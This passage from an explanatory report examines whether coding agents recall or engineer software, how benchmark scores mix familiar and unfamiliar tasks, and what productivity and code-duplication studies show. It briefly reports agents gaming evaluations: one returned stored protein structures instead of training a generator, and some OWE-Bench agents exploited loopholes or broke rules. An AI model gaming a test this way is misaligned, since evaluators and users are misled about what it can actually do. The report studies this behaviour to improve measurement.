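
MirrorCode goes further by using an uncommon language. Its leaderboard generally requires agents to write each program once in Go and once in Ada, which has much less public code for a model to learn from. An agent that rebuilds a toolkit in Ada is unlikely to have a near copy to reproduce from memory. But Epoch's main score averages the two languages. The gap between them would be more informative about how much agents rely on recall, although it would also reflect their weaker command of Ada.

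Invented languages would be an even stricter test. If a language first appeared after a model's training cutoff, no program in it could be in the training data, and the model would have to learn the rules from a manual. The text and syntax would be unfamiliar, but the problems and methods could still be old ones, such as sorting a list. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because people seldom need software in a language that nobody uses, and a model could do poorly on this test but be very good at a company's ordinary work.

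### Building scientific tools from a description

Rebuilding a program tests whether an agent can match known behaviour. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave agents the more open task of designing and training AI tools for biology. They gave each agent training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

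Two of the three tools have public code. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures. The researchers do not name the third, a commercial program for designing molecules. Its code is not public, so an agent can't have learned it from GitHub, though the agent's training data may include similar tools and discussions of the paper.

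Each of the four models made three attempts to build each tool under each condition, 72 in all. In one of two checks for recall, a language model read the record of every attempt and looked for implementation details that the agent had not been given. It found clear signs of recall in seven attempts and suggestive signs in 17 more. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, which people have copied and adapted for years, four involved RFdiffusion3, and three involved the commercial tool.

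The judge probably raised some false alarms. It flagged more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36), even though an agent with the paper has less need to rely on memory. Some of the flagged details may have come from the paper.

The other check showed that the agents did not paste in the original programs. It compared their code with the public code, counting only identical passages of at least 25 tokens. For ProteinMPNN, the overlap averaged 6.3% for Claude Opus 5 given the abstract, 2.7% for Kimi K3 given the paper, and at most 1.9% in the other cases. For RFdiffusion3, it never exceeded 0.3%.

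On average, Opus 5 reached 101% of ProteinMPNN's published performance when given the abstract and 109.5% when given the paper. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues trained the official ProteinMPNN code under the same 12-hour limit, it reached only 89%. An agent that reproduced the official code exactly should therefore have scored about 89%, so Opus 5 must have changed something to get more out of the time available. It may still have remembered which design choices work. The researchers also think it optimised for the one measure they scored, so it did not necessarily build a better tool.

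All four models matched the commercial tool, averaging between 99% and 102% of its published score. This is the benchmark's closest case to software with no public copy, but the target was easy to reach. The score was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, and there was almost no room for the agents' results to differ.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed, with scores near 100%, but it had not trained a generator. Its program returned known protein structures from a stored list, and 86% to 98% of them were nearly identical to entries in the public protein database. No search for code clones would have caught this, because the code itself was new.

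### Engineering or recombination?

Agents now also build large projects outside benchmarks. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described on Anthropic's website how Claude agents working in parallel had built a C compiler. Whether this demonstrates engineering depends on what we count as engineering.

The case for calling it recombination is that C compilers are among the best-documented programs. Textbooks teach the standard stages of splitting the text into tokens, working out its grammar and producing instructions. Several complete compilers are open source, including tinycc, which is a ProgramBench task. A model has probably seen every stage many times. The language also has a published standard, so nobody had to decide what a C compiler should do.

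But most compilers that people write also follow the textbook design, and we would normally call building one engineering, because the difficulty is in making the stages agree with each other over many thousands of lines. A small disagreement between two stages can produce programs that crash for no visible reason. Knowing every stage from a textbook doesn't prevent this, just as having both lines of the order-confirmation example doesn't put them in the right order.

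The same question applies to Gotree, where the measurements are better. Claude Opus 4.7 had to work out the behaviour of more than 40 commands and make them work together, and it passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. That is a lot of integration for an agent working alone. But the original developers had already decided which commands the toolkit should have, what each should print and how it should handle bad input. A programmer building something for a client has to settle these questions first, and the client often isn't sure of the answers.

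Yang and colleagues found that agents also organise their programs differently from people. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Agents wrote far fewer functions and made them longer. This is further evidence against copying, because a project reproduced from memory would tend to keep its structure. It isn't evidence of good design. Some of the missing lines probably belong to features that the solution lacks, and long functions in a few files can be hard for the next programmer to change, which hidden tests of behaviour don't measure.

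The dispute is therefore about the difference between new text and new combinations of familiar parts. The benchmarks show that agents can write and integrate a large program without copying the reference program's text. They show much less about whether agents can decide what to build, because the reference program already specifies that. The private billing task in Real-SWE comes closer to testing this, because the agent had to discover one company's rules and fit familiar services to them.

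### Algorithms that nobody had found

No training data can contain a method that nobody knew when the model was trained. OpenAI's models produced such methods in October and November 2026 for the discrete Fourier transform, a calculation that converts a list of *n* numbers, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies in it:

X(k) = Σ x(j) × e^(−2πi·jk/n), with j running from 0 to n − 1

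Calculating each of the *n* results of a Fourier transform separately takes about *n*² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which programmers have used since the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n* steps. It separates the numbers in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half in the same way and combines the two. On October 6, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, both for this transform and for multiplying whole numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. On November 24, OpenAI went much further and proved that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough for the transform, and that no method can work with fewer. The proof, which a computer has checked, applies to the standard model of the problem, in which an algorithm can only add numbers and multiply them by constants.

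For a list of a million numbers, *n*² is a trillion, *n* log *n* is about 20 million and *n* times the square root of log *n* is about 4.5 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which can make a method with fewer steps in theory slower on a real computer, so the new algorithms may be novel without being useful in practice.

The discovery refutes the narrow claim that models can only reproduce near copies of what they have seen. The models may well have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. The discovery is less informative about ordinary software. The Fourier transform has an exact definition, and a computer can check a proof about it line by line, so wrong answers get caught. Most company software has no such definition and no complete check, so a model that is excellent at finding new algorithms could still misjudge what a billing department wants.

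### How reliably can they do it?

The best model on E2E-SWE failed a third of the tasks, even with a complete specification for each. Faulty tasks explain few of these failures. Ding and colleagues had a language model examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models, and it attributed at least one failure to the task in only 29 attempts. Correcting for these would have turned 16 of the 744 attempts (2.2%) from failures into successes.

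Results can also vary between attempts at the same task. With the full RFdiffusion3 paper, Claude Opus 5 reached 60% of the published score in one attempt, 7% in another and 1% in the third. The 12-hour limit was part of the difficulty, since the official code reached 0% in the same time. But going by these three attempts, someone who ran the agent once would have had a two-in-three chance of reaching 7% or less.

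Newer models are better than these at most things, but they still fall short on some real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability. One research group's tasks are not a representative sample of software engineering, and the employee standard is Epoch's own judgement. But somebody needed these tasks done, and there was no reference program to match. Whole-program benchmarks provide the least evidence about work of this kind.

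## How should a coding score be read and reported?

Leaderboards usually give each model a single score, the share of a benchmark's tasks that it solved. If models do better on tasks that resemble their training data, this score mixes two success rates:

S = *p*F + (1 − *p*)U

S is the score, *p* is the share of the benchmark's tasks familiar to the model, and F and U are the model's success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks (*a* and *b* in the first section's formula). Leaderboards publish S but rarely *p*, F or U.

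### Two models with the same score

The models and percentages in this table are invented. Familiar tasks make up 80% of the benchmark. The last two columns apply the same F and U to a company where 30% of the work is familiar and to one where 90% is.

| | Familiar tasks (F) | Unfamiliar tasks (U) | Benchmark score (S) | Company with 30% familiar work | Company with 90% familiar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
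| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| Model B | 85% | 60% | 80% | 67.5% | 82.5% |

The two models tie on the leaderboard. The first company would do much better with model B and the second slightly better with model A, but neither could tell this from the published score. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes a programmer who switches to a model with 92% on SWE-bench and gets the same or worse results on their own code. That example is also hypothetical, but the table shows how it could happen without any error in the leaderboard.

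The familiar share also differs between models, because each has its own training data. If an earlier version of model A had the same F and U but only half of the benchmark was familiar to it, it would have scored 65%. The rise to 80% would look like progress, although the model had become no better at either kind of task.

### What can we infer from the score alone?

If we know S and *p*, we know that U is at least (S − *p*) / (1 − *p*), because F cannot exceed 100%. We can therefore infer much more about performance on unfamiliar tasks from a high score than from a middling one.

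| Familiar share of the benchmark | Lowest possible U if S is 80% | Lowest possible U if S is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 94% |
| 80% | 0% | 85% |
| 90% | 0% | 70% |
| 97% or more | 0% | 0% |

The 97% is Claude Opus 5's actual score on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). If a tenth of the tasks were unfamiliar to the model, it solved at least 70% of those. But the fixes had been public for nearly three years or longer, so every task may have been familiar, in which case the score puts no lower limit on U.

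By the first section's formula, a company's own success rate is S − (*p* − *q*)(F − U), where *q* is the familiar share of its work. For a hypothetical score of 80%, with *p* at 80%, *q* at 30% and the gap between F and U unknown, the company's success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If the gap is known to be 25 points but *p* is known only to lie between 50% and 90%, the range narrows to 65% to 75%. In this example, measuring the gap is more useful than measuring *p* precisely.

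In the disguise experiment by Chen and colleagues, scores fell by at most 14 points. As a rough limit, that would put U at 66% or more for a model that scores 80%, although the disguise may not have blocked every kind of memory.

### Scores by similarity band

The most direct way to fill in the formula is to group a benchmark's tasks by how close they are to the training data and publish a score for each group. Riddell and colleagues did this for StarCoder on MBPP. Doing the same for another model requires its result on every task and a search of its training data.

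Publishing the result for each task is easier than searching the training data for duplicates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench*, for example, lists whether one agent solved each of 6,271 tasks, so anyone could regroup them. Only the developer can search a closed model's data, although it could publish the bands without releasing the data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded just 1% of Olmo 3's earlier training data because the work is expensive, and they think they still missed many duplicates. Simple text matching misses even more. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, reports no sign that its tasks derive from HumanEval or MBPP, but notes that the check cannot rule out tasks with the same content in different words.

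Developers also have a reason not to look for benchmark puzzles in their training data. Olmo 3's developers evaluated it on ZebraLogic, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the model's fine-tuning data. They could find this only because the data is public, and they warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. If readers did, developers who publish their data would look worse than those who keep it private.

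Small bands give imprecise scores. If 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are unfamiliar, U has a margin of error of about 10 points. That would be precise enough to tell models A and B apart, but not two models whose U differs by 10 points. Developers should also set the boundaries between bands before they see the scores, or they could choose the boundaries that make their model look best.

Unfamiliar tasks may also be harder. To separate difficulty from familiarity, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, matched SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects, of similar date, size and issue length. They asked models to name the files each fix changed. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones, but with 100 pairs the true gap could be anywhere from −3 to 23 points. The matched fixes were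 also public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them too. The gap therefore measures only the part of the familiarity effect that comes from being in the benchmark.

### Fresh tasks

Another approach is to test models only on tasks from after their training cutoff. LiveCodeBench does this with short coding problems, which Ganhotra says it collects in time-stamped batches. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does it with GitHub issues, which a program collects. The program started with about 450,000 pull requests and kept about 153,400 that resolved an issue, included tests and met several other conditions. A language model then worked out how to install each project. The program ran the tests with and without the human fix, as for SWE-bench, and kept 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The leaderboard uses a smaller set of recent tasks.

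One version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the tasks from March and April 2025. Part of that gap may come from worse tasks, because nobody checked the newer tasks by hand. The researchers trained a model to judge whether a task's tests were fair, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. The tasks also vary between batches. GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April, although both batches were newer than its training cutoff.

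The February 2026 batch of the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) has 57 tasks from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The leaderboard lists a margin of error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this only reflects how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks. As an estimate of the model's success on all tasks of this kind, the score has a margin of error of about 12 points. The top 20 entries are within 7.3 points of each other, so their order could easily change with another batch.

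Fresh tasks also become outdated quickly. The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, so every task in the February batch was too old for it under this rule. The rule is strict because a model's training cutoff usually falls months before its release, but outsiders often have no better date to use.

### Why a fresh task can still be familiar

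A fresh task has a new fix but may be the same kind of task as thousands of older ones. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) call this a new item built on an old template. They cite models that do well on newly written maths problems but often fail when someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause.

SWE-rebench shows how this could happen with code. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks so that developers could train agents on them, and the leaderboard's tasks come from the same program. An agent trained on the published tasks has never seen the fixes for the leaderboard's tasks, but it has had a lot of practice with tasks of the same form, and a cutoff date can't remove that familiarity.

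This matters if the practice doesn't carry over to other work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* compared models, including some trained on records of agents solving SWE-bench tasks, on a new set of tests based on Django, where rankings from the usual benchmarks often did not hold. A score on fresh tasks is therefore a better estimate than a score on old ones, but still a mix of F and U.

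### Private tasks, altered code and checks for copying

Experts can write tasks that have never been public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 such tasks for 87 open-source projects, and 76 of the tasks remain secret. The typical request is 148 words long and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines, so each task takes an engineer a lot of work to prepare. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The benchmark gives partial credit, so these scores are not success rates. Its makers also chose tasks that are hard for current models. Because the projects are public, an agent may have been trained on their code even though the request is new.

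Angulo and colleagues think answers can reach a model in five ways, and keeping tasks secret prevents only one of them. The material behind a secret task may still be public, the model may have learned about later events that reveal the answer, the task may follow a familiar pattern, or an agent may find the answer during the test. Yang, Qin and their colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks, and seven led directly to the solution. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

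Altering the code, as Chen and colleagues did, lets the same task serve as both the familiar and the unfamiliar version, but the alteration may introduce errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five ways such tests can go wrong unnoticed, including one that its researchers introduced while fixing another. Researchers should at least confirm that the original solution, with the same alterations, still passes.

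Checking a model's output for copied text takes less work, and Ding and colleagues used containment to do this for whole programs. Such checks work worse for small fixes. Yang, Qin and their colleagues built a checker that looked for exact lines of the human fix in a model's answer. It flagged two of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers, and human reviewers judged both to be false alarms. The team also could not establish that the checker would catch most real cases, so a clean result from such a checker is weak evidence that a model wrote its own solution.

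### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, a record that accompanies each score. It should state:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- which details the tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
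- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the tasks were. He also criticizes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can calculate a model's score on only the sound tasks.

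That second score may be higher than the first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed faulty tasks from five benchmarks, and the average score rose on all of them, by several points on the SWE-bench family and by about 13 points on DABstep. Removing memorized tasks, however, would tend to lower scores. An audit trail should therefore report the two corrections separately, because their effects could cancel out in a combined score and make a flawed benchmark look accurate.

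*OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long engineering tasks, shows that such a record is feasible. Its makers reviewed all 2,912 attempts behind the leaderboard and set eight scores to zero because the agents had exploited a loophole or broken a rule. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the ranking did not change. On one design task, they also set zero at the score that a copy of a public reference would earn, so copying it earns no points.

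Few publications come close to this. Angulo and colleagues had two people classify 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. They found that 39% gave separate scores for different groups of tasks, 13% fully described the agent software and the budget, and none addressed all five routes. The two people often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that allows "unknown" as an answer, since outsiders can't check a closed model's training data. This seems sensible, because requiring certainty would mostly reward guessing.

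### Should familiar tasks count for less?

Even if most of a benchmark is familiar, a company's work may be just as familiar, which is a good reason not to adjust the score, as the first section explained. Discounting familiar tasks would lead the company in the table with 90% familiar work to choose model B and succeed less often.

Spiesberger and colleagues have two replies to developers who aim to cover every common task in training. First, these developers should disclose that aim, because people usually read a benchmark score as evidence of ability on new problems. Second, it is unclear whether a model that handles everything close to its training data would be as useful as one that can go beyond it. The first reply is stronger because it requires only disclosure. The second depends on how much work lies outside the training data, which nobody has measured.

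Tasks whose exact fix was in the training data should still be excluded from the score, because models rarely have that advantage in real work. Publishers don't need to decide how much the remaining familiar tasks should count. If they publish F and U, each reader can apply their own *q*.

A company can also avoid the formula by testing models on its own past work. It could take 50 recently completed changes, have the agent attempt each one from the code as it was before the change, and count how many it gets right. With 50 changes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the tests must accept any correct solution. But this measures the success rate the company cares about, on code that is probably not in the training data.

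## What does duplication imply for claims about developer productivity?

A company that knows how often an agent succeeds on its tasks still doesn't know how much time the agent saves. Claims about time saved usually come from studies that timed developers on a set of tasks, or from counts of the code they produced. Repetition in software can distort both, because the timed tasks may be more familiar to the model than the company's work, and a count of code includes copies.

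### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI makes a share *f* of it *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − *f*) hours, and the faster part now takes 100 × *f*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program runs on more processors. The table uses a tenfold speed-up (*s* = 10).

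| Share of time that AI speeds up (*f*) | Hours left out of 100 | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 46 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 19 | 5.26 | 10 |

The same tool would make one developer five times as fast and another only 1.37 times as fast. A trial with only familiar tasks measures *s*, the speedup on those tasks. A company still has to measure *f*, the share of its own work that is familiar.

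That *f* is a share of developer time, so it differs from *q*, the familiar share of real work in the first section's formula, if *q* counts tasks. If 60% of a company's tasks are familiar but each takes half as long as an unfamiliar one, familiar work fills only 43% of the time, and the overall speed-up is 1.63 instead of the 2.17 that an *f* of 60% would give. Estimates of *f* also have to use data from before the company adopted AI. In the 60% row of the table, familiar work takes up only 13% of the developer's time after adoption, so current timesheets would lead to a large underestimate of *f*.

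*Academia x Industry* (2026) takes a rough value for *f* from a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers. They spent about 44% of their time on coding, fixing bugs, testing, documentation, code review and other tasks that AI can help with. Making all of these tasks ten times as fast would give an overall speed-up of 1.66.

AI may also help a little with the remaining work, or slow it down. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version of the formula, in which each kind of work has its own share of the original time (*w*) and its own speed-up:

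speed-up = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

If 60% of the work becomes ten times as fast but the other 40% takes 19% longer, the overall speed-up is 1.87.

The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that people do one task at a time and that their mix of tasks stays the same. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that generating code faster may save no time if the code would have to wait for a scheduled review anyway. But a developer who works on something else while an agent runs may gain more than the formula predicts. People also do more of a task when it takes less effort, which changes the mix.

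Duplication studies are also hard to use for estimating *f* because code that looks very familiar can still need a lot of human time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to decisions and treats a decision as novel if the agent can't predict what the person wants. In Real-SWE's billing task, for example, the parts were familiar, but an agent could not have guessed which customers were exempt. Liang's model assumes that the novel share stays fixed, though he acknowledges that an agent that learned during the task could break this assumption. Even with the share fixed at 30% in his simulation, a more capable agent cut human effort by more than half because it made fewer mistakes and caught more of them itself.

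### Trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of the time.

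Becker and colleagues at METR measured familiarity by asking developers, for the second half of the tasks, to rate in advance their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5. The researchers call this moderate evidence, because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about groups of tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes, estimated that AI had saved three hours on that task.

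But these ratings describe how familiar a task was to the developer, while the earlier sections were about how familiar a task is to the model. The two can have opposite effects, because AI has little to improve when the developer has done a task many times, but it should do well when its training data contains many close matches. The trial didn't measure familiarity to the model, but the projects averaged ten years in age and 23,000 stars, so earlier versions of their code were almost certainly in the models' training data. AI still didn't help. Some developers said this was because it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line has to stay so that older data still works.

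The tools in that trial are now well over a year old. METR (2026) began a second one in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

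The true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR considers the results an unreliable measure of the current effect.

The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones, where we might expect AI to help more, but these developers' measured gain was smaller. Chance could explain this, and so could the missing tasks, since people held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

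### New projects, old projects and rare languages

A much larger data set does show bigger gains on newer projects. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) presents Stanford research on more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. The researchers measured output with a model trained to rate each code change as a panel of 10 to 15 experts would. The table shows the estimated gains from AI, based on data up to early 2025.

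| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing projects | 15–20% | 0–10% |
| Popular languages, such as Python and Java | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Rare languages, such as COBOL and Haskell | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

Denisov-Blanch presents these figures as rough guidelines. For simple tasks in new projects, the heading above the first row's figures gives 30–35%, so a difference of a few points means little.

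Suppose a company tries AI on simple tasks in a new project and productivity rises 37%. If the company spends only 20% of its time on such work and the rest on complex changes to existing systems, where the gain is 5%, the general formula gives an overall gain of about 10%.

These results fit the idea that models do better the more similar code they have seen. Popular languages have more public code, and new projects can use common libraries in the usual way. But the researchers inferred this without comparing the companies' code with any training data. COBOL programs also tend to be old and large, which makes them harder to change regardless of what the model has learned. Within the popular languages, simple tasks gained about ten points more than complex ones, so the amount of public code can't be the only factor.

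*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that also fits, but it is again weak evidence. The paper combined 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025 and measured each effect as the difference in averages divided by the spread of individual results. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be due to chance. An effect of 0.73 means that the average developer with AI did better than about 77% of those without it, and an effect of 0.19 means about 58%.

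Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained. In one widely cited experiment, developers with AI wrote a basic web server in JavaScript 56% faster. Becker and colleagues note that this task probably resembles a large amount of training data, which would give AI an unfair advantage. A clone search could test this for any open model. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between programming languages, but they could easily have missed one because they had so few studies, most of them on Python or a mixture of languages.

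Gains in the field also depend on the developer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, contrasts the web-server result with a field experiment on 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks a week with AI. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the gain was larger for developers who had joined their company more recently. This difference again concerns how familiar the work is to the developer. None of these studies measured how close the tasks were to a model's training data, so the values of *s* for familiar and unfamiliar work are still guesses.

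### What does a count of code measure?

Suppose a program needs to check a customer's address in five places. One developer writes a ten-line function and calls it five times, which takes 15 lines. Another lets an agent write the ten lines out in each place, which takes 50. Both programs do the same thing, but the second developer has produced more than three times as much code. If the check has a bug, the second developer may also make five fixes instead of one, and these will count as extra output if productivity is measured by the number of changes.

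"Share of code written by AI" has the same problem. If people write 1,000 lines and AI writes 1,000, the share is 50%. If AI instead writes 3,000 lines for the same features, because it copies code it could have reused, the share rises to 75%. *Vibe Coding* lists a 2025 report that AI had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the startups in one group funded by the investor Y Combinator, and classes it as a measure of displacement, not productivity. The figure shows how much of the code AI wrote, but not whether the startups finished more software or how much of the code was needed.

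In the first METR trial, developers took longer to finish tasks with AI, but measuring their output in lines of code would have made AI look like a large improvement. They wrote 47% more lines with AI for each hour that they had expected a task to take without it, although chance could explain that difference. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

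In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several productivity measures for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
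|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and decide what to release, which is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law. Duplicated and wordy code may explain part of the gap between lines and releases, but the researchers did not measure duplication. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one may contain a new feature and another a corrected typo. Even so, a 30% increase in releases is hard to reconcile with claims that developers have become many times as productive. The number of new apps in the main app stores also rose, but total use of newly launched apps did not.

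Output counts can also mislead when they compare people who use AI heavily with people who don't. GitClear, which sells tools for analyzing code changes, made this comparison in January 2026 and found that the two groups' output differed by "orders of magnitude". According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), the best developers had been making the most of AI all along, so much of the difference may come from who chooses to use it.

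In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), another talk on the Stanford data, Denisov-Blanch estimates that an apparent productivity gain of 30% to 40% shrinks to 15% to 20% after subtracting the rework and bug fixes that AI creates. At one company, adopting AI raised pull requests by 14% but useful output by only 1%, and rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level. He recommends counting delivered functions instead of commits or lines.

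### Is code becoming more repetitive?

The most widely reported figures come from GitClear and GitKraken, which makes software for managing code. They analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, about a quarter of them in commits made with AI. LeadDev reports that duplication rose by 81%, counting as duplicated any five or more consecutive meaningful lines that also occur elsewhere. This method would catch type 1 clones but miss most other types.

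LeadDev also reports that reuse fell by 70%, but this figure measures moved code, which is lines that programmers relocated while reorganizing a program. Programmers often move code so that several parts of a program can share it, so a drop suggests less reuse but doesn't show it directly. The 35% fall in calls to existing functions is more direct evidence.

One reason for caution is that GitClear sells measurements of code quality and benefits from reports that quality is falling. The data also begin in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, although LeadDev describes the comparison as being with "pre-AI times". The article gives the increase but not the starting level, and a rise from 1% to 1.8% would matter much less than one from 10% to 18%.

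GitClear's reports are hard to reconcile with each other, too. The previous one, which LeadDev also covered, analyzed 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024. It used nearly the same definition of a duplicate. If both reports measured the same thing, duplication must have fallen steeply afterwards, but GitClear doesn't claim that, so the reports probably counted duplicates differently.

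The 81% increase is also large for a change that supposedly comes from a quarter of commits. If the other three quarters were as repetitive as before, the AI-assisted commits would have to contain more than four times as much duplication as commits did before. Perhaps they do, especially if they are larger. But developers may also use AI without leaving a trace in the commit, or may have started copying more for other reasons.

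Independent researchers have found less. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre et al., 2026) examined 50 long-lived open-source projects that had started using coding agents by 2026. The table gives the share of duplicated lines in the median project.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java (25 projects) | 6.4% | 6.25% | 6.35% |
| Python (25 projects) | 3.35% | 4.30% | 3.55% |

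These figures cover all the code in a project, including code from before AI, while GitClear looked only at changes. If a quarter of a project's code is new, and the new code is 81% more repetitive than the old, a project that started at 6% duplication would reach only 7.2%. The Java projects show no sign of even that increase, but a rise of one point could easily go unnoticed among 25 projects. These are also well-run projects with several main contributors, who may reject copies that a small company would accept.

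Marchezan and colleagues also compared functions with their closest matches in the same project. In Java, functions added after 2021 resembled each other less than older ones, which seems to contradict GitClear. However, the older group had about ten times as many functions, and a larger group usually contains closer matches, so the difference in group size may explain part of the drop.

A study of individual changes points the other way. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to compare the new functions in each pull request with the project's existing functions, and recorded the highest similarity. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, across 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. Both averages are very low for a closest match, probably because many pull requests added no function and scored zero. If so, part of the gap may only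 show that agents add new functions more often.

### Does duplication cost less when AI maintains the code?

Duplicated code is hard to maintain mainly because someone has to change every copy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which inconsistent updates to copies were a major source of bugs. A developer might fix the original function and miss the copy that an agent wrote last month.

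An agent that can search an entire project in seconds might make missed copies much less of a problem. If a person has a 90% chance of finding each of four other copies, they will find all four 66% of the time. For an agent with a 99% chance, it is 96%. Copies can also be useful, since a team can change its own copy without breaking anyone else's program. Marchezan and colleagues cite research from 2008 that documents good reasons for cloning code. Their own results partly support this optimistic view, since the projects had 7% fewer "code smells" (patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain) per function in 2026 than in 2021. Agents can also remove duplication. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents built to reorganize existing code on their own.

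The evidence that teams use agents this way is much weaker. In GitClear's data, changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74% between 2023 and 2026. Reviewers may not be catching the copies either. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive on agents' pull requests than on people's, even though the agents' code was more redundant.

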